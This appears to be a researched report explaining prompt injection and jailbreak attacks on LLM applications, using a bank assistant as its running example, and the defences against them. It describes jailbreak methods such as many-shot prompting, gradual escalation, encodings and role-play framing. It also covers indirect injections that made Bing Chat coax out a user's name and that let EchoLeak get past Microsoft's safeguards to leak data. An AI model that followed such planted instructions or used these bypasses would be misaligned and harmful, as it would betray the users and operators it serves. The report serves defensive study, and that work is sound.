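# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in LLM applications: attacks, detection and defences

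## What an LLM application is, and what attackers want from it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. An LLM application, such as a customer-service assistant, coding tool or e-mail summariser, is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output. The text often includes documents and the results of other programs. Because the model takes its instructions as text, people can attack these applications with text. Some attackers are users who want an answer that the system should refuse. Others plant instructions in a web page or an e-mail and wait for the model to process it, without opening the application themselves.

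### One request, from message to e-mail

The running example is a bank's assistant that answers customers, reads the bank's documents and those that customers upload, and can send e-mail. Suppose a customer uploads a letter from a building contractor, asks whether the home loan covers the invoice, and asks the assistant to e-mail a summary.

The application starts with the system prompt, in which the bank's developers instruct the model to discuss only the bank's products, disclose account data only to the account holder, and waive no fees. It then adds the customer's message. Next, it searches the bank's files for passages about home loans and adds the best matches, followed by the text of the contractor's letter and a description of the available tools, such as an account lookup and an e-mail function. Finally, it splits all this into tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and passes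 them to the model as a single sequence x₁, …, xₙ.

The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. The output may be prose, which the application shows to the customer, or a request in a fixed format to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the sequence and calls the model again. In this example, the model might first request the loan record, then compose the summary, then request the e-mail. The bank's software, not the model, sends the e-mail in response to text that the model produced. A model that carries out tasks through such tool calls is an agent.

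By the time the e-mail goes out, the sequence contains text written by the bank's developers, the customer, the contractor, and everyone who has typed a payment reference into a transfer to that account, and the bank can vouch for very few of them.

### Why nothing in the sequence separates instructions from data

Each x in the formula above is a token, and the formula doesn't record who wrote it. Developers mark the origin of text with special tags that open and close each role (system, user, tool and so on), and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

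Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put messages by real users from 200 conversations inside tool tags. Across four models, the classifier still identified these messages as user text with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and as tool output with at most 20%, so the models represented text that sounded like a user's mostly as user text despite its tags.

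In the same paper, the researchers tried 1,000 times to make an agent leak a file, keeping the planted command constant and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% where it registered most. The internal measurements come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it remains open whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way. The tags and the training do offer some protection. In a separate test with a plain planted command, most of the models that Ye and colleagues attacked leaked the file in 0 to 2% of runs, though the smallest did so in 26%. The researchers attribute this resistance to familiarity with known attack patterns, but whatever the reason, role tags influence the model's behaviour and don't guarantee it.

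Security engineers met a similar problem in databases decades ago. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and careless programs paste a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a command of their own can then read or delete the data. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database engine treats the input as a value and never as a command.

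A language model has no such second channel, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He points out that a database engine processes commands and values in inherently different ways, whereas a model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model then treats that line as an instruction instead of data.

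Developers looked for a way to separate instructions from data in prompts. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wished for an interface with separate slots for the two. Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already sold a model with those slots, and that attacks through the data slot still worked. Separate slots give no protection if the model can still follow instructions in either one. Riley Goodside, who had published the first widely noticed demonstrations of the attack, proposed quoting the user's text in a strict data format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that got through anyway. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that parameterised prompts, which would keep instructions and data separate, were extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures.

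Because the analogy fails, David C argues that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The contractor has no right to send e-mail from the bank's systems, but the assistant does, and its input includes the contractor's letter. Classical confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argues that this one cannot. Developers can therefore only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should keep LLMs out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is a judgement about today's models, not a proof about all possible ones, but three years of attempts at separation had produced nothing to contradict it.

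### Who attacks, and who is harmed

In September 2022 Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. A warning in the developer's prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. On 12 September Willison, a software developer, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection. Willison (2025) credits the term to an earlier tweet, of 13 May 2022, and the security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May. Later in 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied two aims of such attacks, which they called goal hijacking (making the model do something else) and prompt leaking (making it print its instructions).

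Both aims appeared in real attacks almost at once. A recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post mentioning remote work. Willison reports that within days, strangers had made it threaten the US president and repeat its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work.

Nobody lost anything over that bot. At a bank the same weakness has victims, and they differ with the attack:

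| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Example at the bank | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | A fraudster obtains a polished phishing message that the model's developer meant it to refuse | People outside the conversation |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | A customer overrides the rule against waiving fees and obtains a written promise of a refund | The bank |
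| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Hidden text in the contractor's letter makes the assistant e-mail the customer's balance to a stranger | The customer |
| System prompt extraction | Usually the user | A would-be attacker gets the assistant to print its standing instructions | The bank, whose rules the attacker can now study |

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Prompt injection is input that overrides or redirects the instructions an application gave its model. It is direct when the user supplies it and indirect when a third party places it in content that the model reads. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect variant in 2023. An attacker may use an injection to extract the system prompt, often as a first step towards a more effective injection.

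In the indirect case, the customer is honest and has made a reasonable request, so suspending their account, a sensible response to a persistent jailbreaker, would punish the victim. The harmful act may also look innocent, because a bank's assistant emails summaries all day and only the address on this one is wrong. Willison made the same point in 2023 in his blog series *Prompt injection*, using the example of a personal assistant that summarises its owner's inbox and finds an instruction in a stranger's message to forward everything and delete the originals.

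Sources define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, counts jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. SC Media notes that OWASP's 2025 list has a separate entry for system prompt leakage. Willison (2024) objects to treating jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. In definitions quoted in Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he says prompt injection requires a developer's trusted prompt to be joined to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a role with more authority, such as the system prompt.

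Willison's test is weak in deployed products. Almost everything a user types into the bank's assistant sits next to a trusted system prompt, so the test would count almost every jailbreak there as a prompt injection. This report instead separates the two by whose rules the attacker breaks. A jailbreak breaks the model developer's rules about what to refuse, while a prompt injection breaks the application's instructions about its task, and a single message can do both.

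The ease of these attacks is not a measure of how much damage they have done so far. Prompt injection still ranks first in OWASP's newer list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, although practitioners are more concerned about it than the record of real incidents would suggest. The ranking is a reason to design against prompt injection, but it is poor evidence of how often the attack succeeds in practice.

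### Where a defence can sit

The path of the customer's request also gives the places where the bank can intervene:

- Before the model runs, the application can screen the customer's message, the retrieved documents and the tool results. It may use fixed rules or a classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or disallowed.
- Inside the prompt, developers can word the instructions carefully and mark outside text as data. The model's developer can also train it to resist.
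- Before the customer sees an answer, the application can check it and withhold it.
- Between the model and its tools, ordinary code can decide which calls go through, for instance by allowing e-mail only to the address on file.
- Afterwards, staff can search the logs, suspend accounts and repair what failed. Attackers usually need several tries, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

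Four terms recur in the discussion of all these defences. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a defence blocks. A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular defence in use.

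Defences at these places vary in strength. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) divides the route from input to output into four checkpoints and finds that current systems are strongest where they inspect the literal wording of the input. They are weaker against attackers who disguise their intent and against techniques aimed at the output. David C puts more trust in the code around the tools, because its limits hold even when the model has been manipulated. Such limits would protect the customer with the contractor's letter, since an e-mail function that can reach only the address on file cannot send the balance to a stranger. They would not stop the fraudster, who wants only the text of a phishing message.

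## How users try to obtain refused answers

A fraudster who asks the bank's assistant for a convincing phishing message will usually get a refusal, because the model's developer trained it to decline such requests. If the fraudster asks for the same message for a crime novel, the model may write it. The message is equally harmful either way, so something about the wording must make the model less likely to refuse.

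### Two causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, and later research still starts from them.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some successful jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two aims against the third. For example, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement, and the model complies because that instruction is harmless. In the model's training text, refusals almost never follow such an opening, so the model becomes less likely to refuse once it has written one.

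Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based, training maximised roughly this quantity:

reward − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The reward represents human raters' approval, and β and γ are positive weights. The last two terms keep the model fluent, but they also mean that safety training involves a trade-off between refusing and continuing the text plausibly. Training a larger model on the same objective involves the same trade-off.

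The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a wide range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can follow instructions in forms that those examples never covered. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, which protected it from this attack.

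To test both ideas, the researchers ran 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests. The table shows the share of requests each model answered.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated cheerful opening | 22% | 0% |
| Dictated neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
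| A popular role-play script | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The comparison between the two openings supports the first cause, since the attack mostly stops working when the opening is only a greeting and the model can still refuse. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect how either model was trained. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

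No role-play attack succeeded against Claude in these tests, which suggests that its developer, Anthropic, had trained it against that technique. The training did not stop other techniques from working, and it made Claude refuse even a harmless request written as a role-play script.

### Old techniques in new combinations

Combinations of jailbreak techniques worked best in 2023. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a plausible explanation with its hypothesis that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

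In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested combinations of jailbreak techniques on a large scale in the summer of 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, including fictional framings, encodings, planted examples of compliance and false claims of authority. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers quickly block prompts that circulate widely. They then generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester composed another 500. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains.

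Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the tester's met that standard. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 did. None did against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and probably more than $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

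The mechanisms from 2023 still defeat some leading models and fail against others. The test supports only limited conclusions about the resistant models, because every attack was fixed in advance and the researchers reached the models through the companies' own services, which may add filters. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the model's training or the filters stopped the attack. The test also covered the subjects that developers guard most heavily.

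### Fiction, professional roles and personas

Users can present a request as part of a story or a game, claim a profession that would justify it, or assign the model a character with looser rules. These framings exploit competing objectives, because the model should also be good at writing fiction and helping professionals. They also exploit the fact that a request's purpose can change whether it is acceptable. In a post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic notes that attackers and hired security testers ask for many of the same things, and differ in who they are and who authorised the work. A model cannot verify either from text alone, so any defence that relies on the stated purpose is weak here. For the riskiest of these shared tasks, Anthropic chose to block the request whatever the user claims.

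Reframing a refused request still works on leading models when no classifier blocks the response. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI asked models to mark military targets in simulated drone footage. GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to the plain request, and in 92% once the researchers described the scene as a video game, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the share rose from 36% to 82%. These figures don't measure whether the models marked the right targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* adds that the researchers encountered no classifier that blocked a response, so the models' training was the only obstacle. Restyling the images to look like game graphics also reduced Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in one sequence from roughly 90% to about 20%.

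Persuasion without a fictional frame has a similar effect. *LJ-Bench* (2026) reworded requests using five persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority or evidence. On the Gemini models it tested, this worked nearly as well as an attack that revises its wording after each failure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed. It concluded that the models differed more in their susceptibility to persuasion than to automated search. Fable 5.1 had its worst results on requests about psychological manipulation, at 45.6%.

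### Disguised text and less-used languages

Encodings, ciphers, deliberate misspellings and translation are the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation. The model can decode the request, but its refusal training may not extend to that form. Disguising a request also gets it past any filter less capable than the model. For example, neither a word list nor a small classifier that cannot decode the message will detect an encoded request. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

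Wei and colleagues also warned that stronger models would follow more ciphers and so give attackers more openings. That has not happened with familiar ciphers. *aiXamine* (2026) rates models' resistance to cipher attacks from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. GPT-4o scored 65 and Claude 3.5 scored 72, while among later models GPT-5 scored 97, Gemini 3 scored 96 and Claude 4.5 scored nearly 100. Developers most likely extended their training and filters to these ciphers. That would be consistent with the original theory, because Wei and colleagues claimed only that scale alone would not close the gap.

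The gap reopens when a model gains a new way of decoding text. In August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, showed that Grok would decrypt and follow instructions supplied with their key. Filters missed the instructions because they scan input as static text and don't decrypt it (SC Media, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, 2026). The decryption happens beyond the input filter, in the trusted environment where the assistant runs code (Townsend, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, 2026). The main demonstration was an indirect prompt injection that hid the instructions on a web page to steal users' data, but the same method also got past Gemini's safety rules.

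The use of less-used languages fits the same theory, since safety examples in them are presumably scarce. Timm and colleagues included translation among their building blocks but combined it with other techniques, so it is unclear how much a change of language achieves on its own against current models.

### Long contexts filled with examples of compliance

Models pick up patterns from their input, an ability known as in-context learning. If a prompt contains several questions each followed by a one-line answer, the model will probably answer the next question in one line. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question they want answered.

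Anil and colleagues, who identified the attack in 2024, found that its effect grows predictably with the number of examples, n. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced their result on a small Llama model. Researchers measure the model's reluctance as L, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the harmful answer. L falls approximately as a power law:

L(n) ≈ C × n^(−α)

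C and α are positive constants fitted to each case. Each doubling of n multiplies L by 2^(−α), so a model that refuses after ten examples may comply after several hundred. The same paper reports this behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and concludes that it doesn't depend on one company's training method.

Neither of the two causes predicts that curve. The attack depends on a general ability to learn from context, which developers want to keep, although a prompt of several hundred exchanges is arguably also unfamiliar to safety training. A cap on message length would help, but it would restrict customers who upload long documents. A filter applied only to the last few thousand words would receive one harmful question without the pattern that precedes it.

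Evidence from later models is limited to small open ones. *PANDAS* (2025) refined the attack and exceeded a 60% success rate with 64 examples on Llama 3.1 8B, but found that adding examples did not always help. The paper suggests that some developers had by then trained their models against long-context attacks. Timm and colleagues also inserted invented exchanges as one of many parts of their attack, and the two strongest models resisted it.

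### Gradual escalation

A user can work toward a refused answer over several turns instead of sending one suspicious message. In Crescendo, the best-known version, the user opens with a harmless question on a related subject, and each later message asks for a small step beyond the model's previous answer. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), which introduced the technique, compares it to the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The user may never state the goal, because the model's answers supply the sensitive content and the user's messages only refer back to them.

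A filter that checks each message separately will therefore classify each one as harmless. To detect where the conversation is heading, it would have to check all of it, including the model's answers. The attack also depends on conversation history, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that models that keep a short history, or none, resist it better. However, shortening the history would make the bank's assistant worse at ordinary conversations about a home loan.

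Defences that work on single messages can fail against multi-turn attacks, even when they act inside the model. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a model trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt its internal computation as it moves towards harmful output. An attacking model had up to ten turns to succeed and could withdraw up to ten failed ones. An automatic scorer classed 54.2% of these attacks as successes. Its results sometimes differed from the researchers' own definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the defence failed.

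Attackers have since automated the conversation. *THRD* (2026) describes systems that try many lines of conversation at once, or divide the planning and checking among several models. It is less clear how often these systems succeed against the best-defended models of 2026. Timm and colleagues used only scripted follow-up messages, some of which refer back to the model's previous answer but are worded the same whatever it contains.

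### Machine-optimised strings

Attackers can also use software to generate attacks. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used automated search to find strings of characters that made models more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Many of these strings look like gibberish. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they work across requests and, to some extent, across models. An attacker can therefore search on an open model, whose internal calculations are visible, and try the result on a closed one. In September 2026 CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described a security researcher whose attacks on small open models had transferred directly to leading commercial systems.

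Both causes apply to these strings. They resemble nothing in the safety training, and the search selects whatever makes an answer more likely than a refusal. Defences built from lists of known attacks are the most vulnerable, because the software can produce a new string when developers block the old one. However, gibberish is easy to spot, and a search that runs against a live service sends many failed requests, which the operator can notice.

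Other search methods produce readable text. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request each time the target refuses. *aiXamine* scores resistance to PAIR at 96 for Claude 4.5, 75 for GPT-5, 38 for Grok 4.1 and 20 for Gemini 3, although all four models scored above 94 against fixed attacks. The red-team study of Claude models used a related method that explores several lines of rewriting at once. This method produced confirmed jailbreaks on 5.0% of requests with Fable 5, 8.5% with Opus 4.8 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1. These rates are low for a single user, but software that works through thousands of requests could still obtain many jailbreaks.

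*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the quality of answers from five Claude models on five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks, though performance still fell on tasks that demand long reasoning. The same paper reports that an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss of quality. Timm and colleagues excluded this attack from their test because searches against a live model cost too much at that scale. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, so their result of zero for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol does not cover such methods.

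### Messages that imitate the system

A user can try to give a message the system prompt's authority by making it look like a policy update, an administrator's note or tool output. The bank's software can remove fake role tags from a customer's message but not the official tone. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models represented text largely by how it sounded rather than by its tags, which suggests why the tone alone may be enough.

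Wei and colleagues' two causes do not explain this class of attack well. The model may face no conflict between helping and refusing, and the input may look entirely familiar. The model fails because it attributes the text to the wrong author. The attack therefore targets the defence of ranking roles. Timm and colleagues, whose building blocks included false authority and invented policies, recommend that developers strengthen this ranking.

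An attacker with direct API access to the model has less need to imitate anything, because API customers often write the system prompt themselves and can also invent earlier turns of the conversation. In 2023, a hostile system prompt made GPT-4 answer 53% of the test requests. The bank's customers can't change the system prompt, which is one advantage of an application over raw access to a model.

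### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

The fraudster could split the task, asking in one conversation how banks word their security notices and in another how to make a letter sound urgent, and then combine the answers. Both questions have honest uses, and a good assistant should answer them. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper overview from November 2026, lists breaking a request into smaller steps as one way around a refusal. Task splitting never gives the model the whole harmful request, unlike splitting a forbidden word into fragments, which only disguises it.

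Task splitting doesn't depend on a failure in the model's training, so neither of the two causes explains it. The harm arises only when someone combines the answers, so a filter that judges each message, or even each conversation, has nothing to detect. An operator can link a customer's conversations in its logs, but the customer can avoid this by opening a second account or putting some of the questions to a competitor's model.

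Kumari does not report how often task splitting succeeds against leading models, and the usual tests would not measure this. For example, Timm and colleagues sent each harmful request whole. A test of task splitting would have to measure how much more the combined answers help someone reach a harmful goal than a search engine would.

### Extracting the system prompt

Some users try to extract the application's system prompt rather than a forbidden answer. This is easy to attempt because the system prompt sits in the same sequence as the rest of the input, and models routinely repeat, summarise and translate text. An instruction to keep the prompt secret competes with the user's request in the way that Wei and colleagues describe. An output filter that looks for the exact wording will miss a translation or a paraphrase. However, a model may invent plausible instructions, so an attacker has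 reason to think the text is genuine only if several conversations produce consistent results.

An attacker who extracted the bank assistant's prompt would learn which subjects the assistant avoids, what tools it can call and how its developers phrased the rule against waiving fees. The attacker could use those details to imitate the bank's instructions more convincingly. They would also get any password or customer details that a developer had carelessly put in the prompt.

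Organisations disagree about how much system prompt leaks matter. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and says it doesn't intend to prevent techniques that reveal them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company for this openness. OWASP lists such leaks as a risk, and a business may have good reason to treat one as a breach if its prompt contains trade secrets, unpublished policies or details of internal systems.

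Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what prompts contain. A general assistant's instructions about tone and format are of little use to an attacker, but a bank's prompt might include the amount above which a transfer triggers a fraud check. The bank can reduce the damage by keeping that number in the software that processes transfers, so that the model never receives it and cannot repeat it.

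## How instructions hidden in outside content reach the model

An attacker who wants a bank customer's balance can use indirect prompt injection, planting an instruction in a document and waiting for the customer to upload it to the bank's assistant. To get a phishing message written, by contrast, a fraudster has to chat with the assistant directly.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept and tried the attack on Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot and mock assistants they built themselves. Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, could read the page the user had open in the browser. Copilot suggests code to programmers as they type. The mock assistants ran on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, and had tools for searching the web, handling e-mail, looking up contacts and saving notes. The researchers kept the tests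 away from other users by giving the mock tools prepared content to return and by opening pages in Bing Chat that existed only on their own computers.

In one test on Bing Chat, a web page contained an invisible instruction to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher posing as a user asked about tomorrow's weather. The model answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website with the name encoded in the address, so a click would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted text stated the goal but no tactics, so the model came up with the small talk and flattery itself.

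Other pages made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, leave out *The New York Times* as a source and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In a mock e-mail assistant, a planted message made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, spreading as a computer worm does. GitHub Copilot was harder to manipulate. Instructions in the comments of a code package could change its suggestions, but they were much less effective in larger programs.

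Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a web page, apparently because its filter didn't check that content.

Greshake and colleagues showed that this attack route existed in a product already on the market. They didn't measure success rates, but they report that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Later test suites such as AgentDojo do provide success rates.

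### One letter at the bank

Suppose the building contractor is dishonest. In his letter, he asks any AI system that handles it to send the customer's account balance to an address he controls. He writes this request in white type on a white background, so the customer sees an ordinary invoice and uploads it.

The application extracts the letter's text and passes it to the model. Extraction removes colour and type size, so the model receives the sentence that was invisible to the customer in the same form as the rest of the letter.

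The model receives that sentence along with the bank's rules and the customer's question. A well-trained model will usually only summarise the invoice. But if it treats the sentence as a request, it produces two tool calls, one to look up the balance and one to send an e-mail.

The bank's software checks whether the session may read the account, and both calls go through because the customer has logged in and the account is hers. The contractor doesn't need a password, and the access checks work correctly. In the bank's logs, the attack looks like a customer checking her balance and sending an e-mail. The attacker acts through her permissions, so the data at risk is hers.

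The contractor may not need to know what the bank's tools are called. In the 2023 experiments, stating a goal was often enough, and the model worked out the steps. But he can't choose when the customer uploads the letter, and unless some data comes back to him, he can't tell whether the attack failed or why. A jailbreaker, by contrast, sees each refusal and can reword the request. The contractor can compensate by sending the same letter to many customers or by testing it beforehand on a similar assistant of his own.

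### Entry points

Any text that an application adds to the model's input can carry an injection. The main entry points differ in who can write to them and how the text reaches the model.

| Entry point | Who can plant text | When the model processes it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, or anyone who can post on the site | The assistant searches the web or summarises the page |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows the address | The user asks about their mail, or software processes it on arrival |
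| Document in a retrieval store | Anyone whose documents the organisation files there | Someone asks a question that matches the document |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier | The application offers the tool to the model |
| Image | Anyone who can supply a picture | The application passes it to a model that accepts images |
| Saved memory | An attacker who has already got an injection in by another route | A later session loads the notes |

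An attacker can choose the victim by sending an e-mail. A web page only reaches people who visit it, although Greshake and colleagues point out that an attacker can attract visitors with ordinary search optimisation. A document planted in a retrieval store, the collection of files that an assistant searches for relevant passages, can affect everyone who asks about its subject until somebody removes it. The attacker first has to get the document into the store, which is difficult if only staff can add documents and easy if the store automatically adds customers' letters.

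Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attackers can insert instructions into tools as well as data. The bank's developers wrote the descriptions of their own account lookup and e-mail function. The risk arises when they connect another company's tool, because that company then writes part of the text the model receives. Developers can't simply train the model to ignore instructions in tool descriptions, because it needs those instructions to use the tools.

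The early evidence on images is weak. Greshake and colleagues had no access to the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and had only some success with smaller models. They expected similar attacks through any other type of input developers added, such as sound.

Saved memory is different because it can make an injection persist across sessions. In one mock assistant, an injection made the model save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. Reading them put the planted instruction back into the model's context, and the model followed it again. Deleting the original web page or e-mail would not have prevented this, because the instruction was now stored in the assistant's own notes.

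An attacker can also combine entry points. In another mock application, an instruction in a web page made the model search for a keyword, and the search returned a longer set of instructions. The text on the first page could therefore be short and easy to overlook. Sometimes users unknowingly give the model the attacker's instruction themselves, for example by pasting text into a chat from a website that silently adds an instruction to whatever visitors copy.

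### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A research team called Aim Labs found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. Ravia (2025) gives the team's account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An attacker can exploit a zero-click vulnerability without the victim clicking on anything. EchoLeak has the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

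The attacker sent an employee one e-mail. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal material relevant to the question. Instructions in the e-mail made the model put the most sensitive details it had into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker's server. The attack put at risk anything Copilot could retrieve for the employee, including files and messages the attacker had no right to see.

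Microsoft had safeguards against each stage. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, drew on the discoverers' research to explain how the attack got past them:

- A classifier screened incoming content for injection attempts. The e-mail read like a normal business request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
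- A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites. The attackers routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list, which fetched the outside address for them.

The e-mail also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed them in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the relevant kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of its answers. These measures close the route that Aim Labs used, but they don't make the model better at distinguishing a request from a document.

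Microsoft's disclosure stated that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers would have struggled to check this, since the attack left so little for them to notice. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but this was a researchers' demonstration, and no organisation is publicly known to have lost data to it.

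EchoLeak's novelty is also debatable. In a short post, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. He traced them all to the "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. The earlier attacks required the victim to click a link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click and got past several safeguards in a row.

### Injections on the public web

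EchoLeak shows what a skilled team can do with a single e-mail. Three studies from the spring of 2026 examined instructions planted in real web pages and found that most were much cruder.

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for well-known phrases from prompt injections, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. The last two steps were needed because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

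Many of the genuine prompt injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners gave AI summarisers helpful guidance, some promoted their business over competitors, and some tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number of injections aimed to steal data, and Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. Some sites had commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

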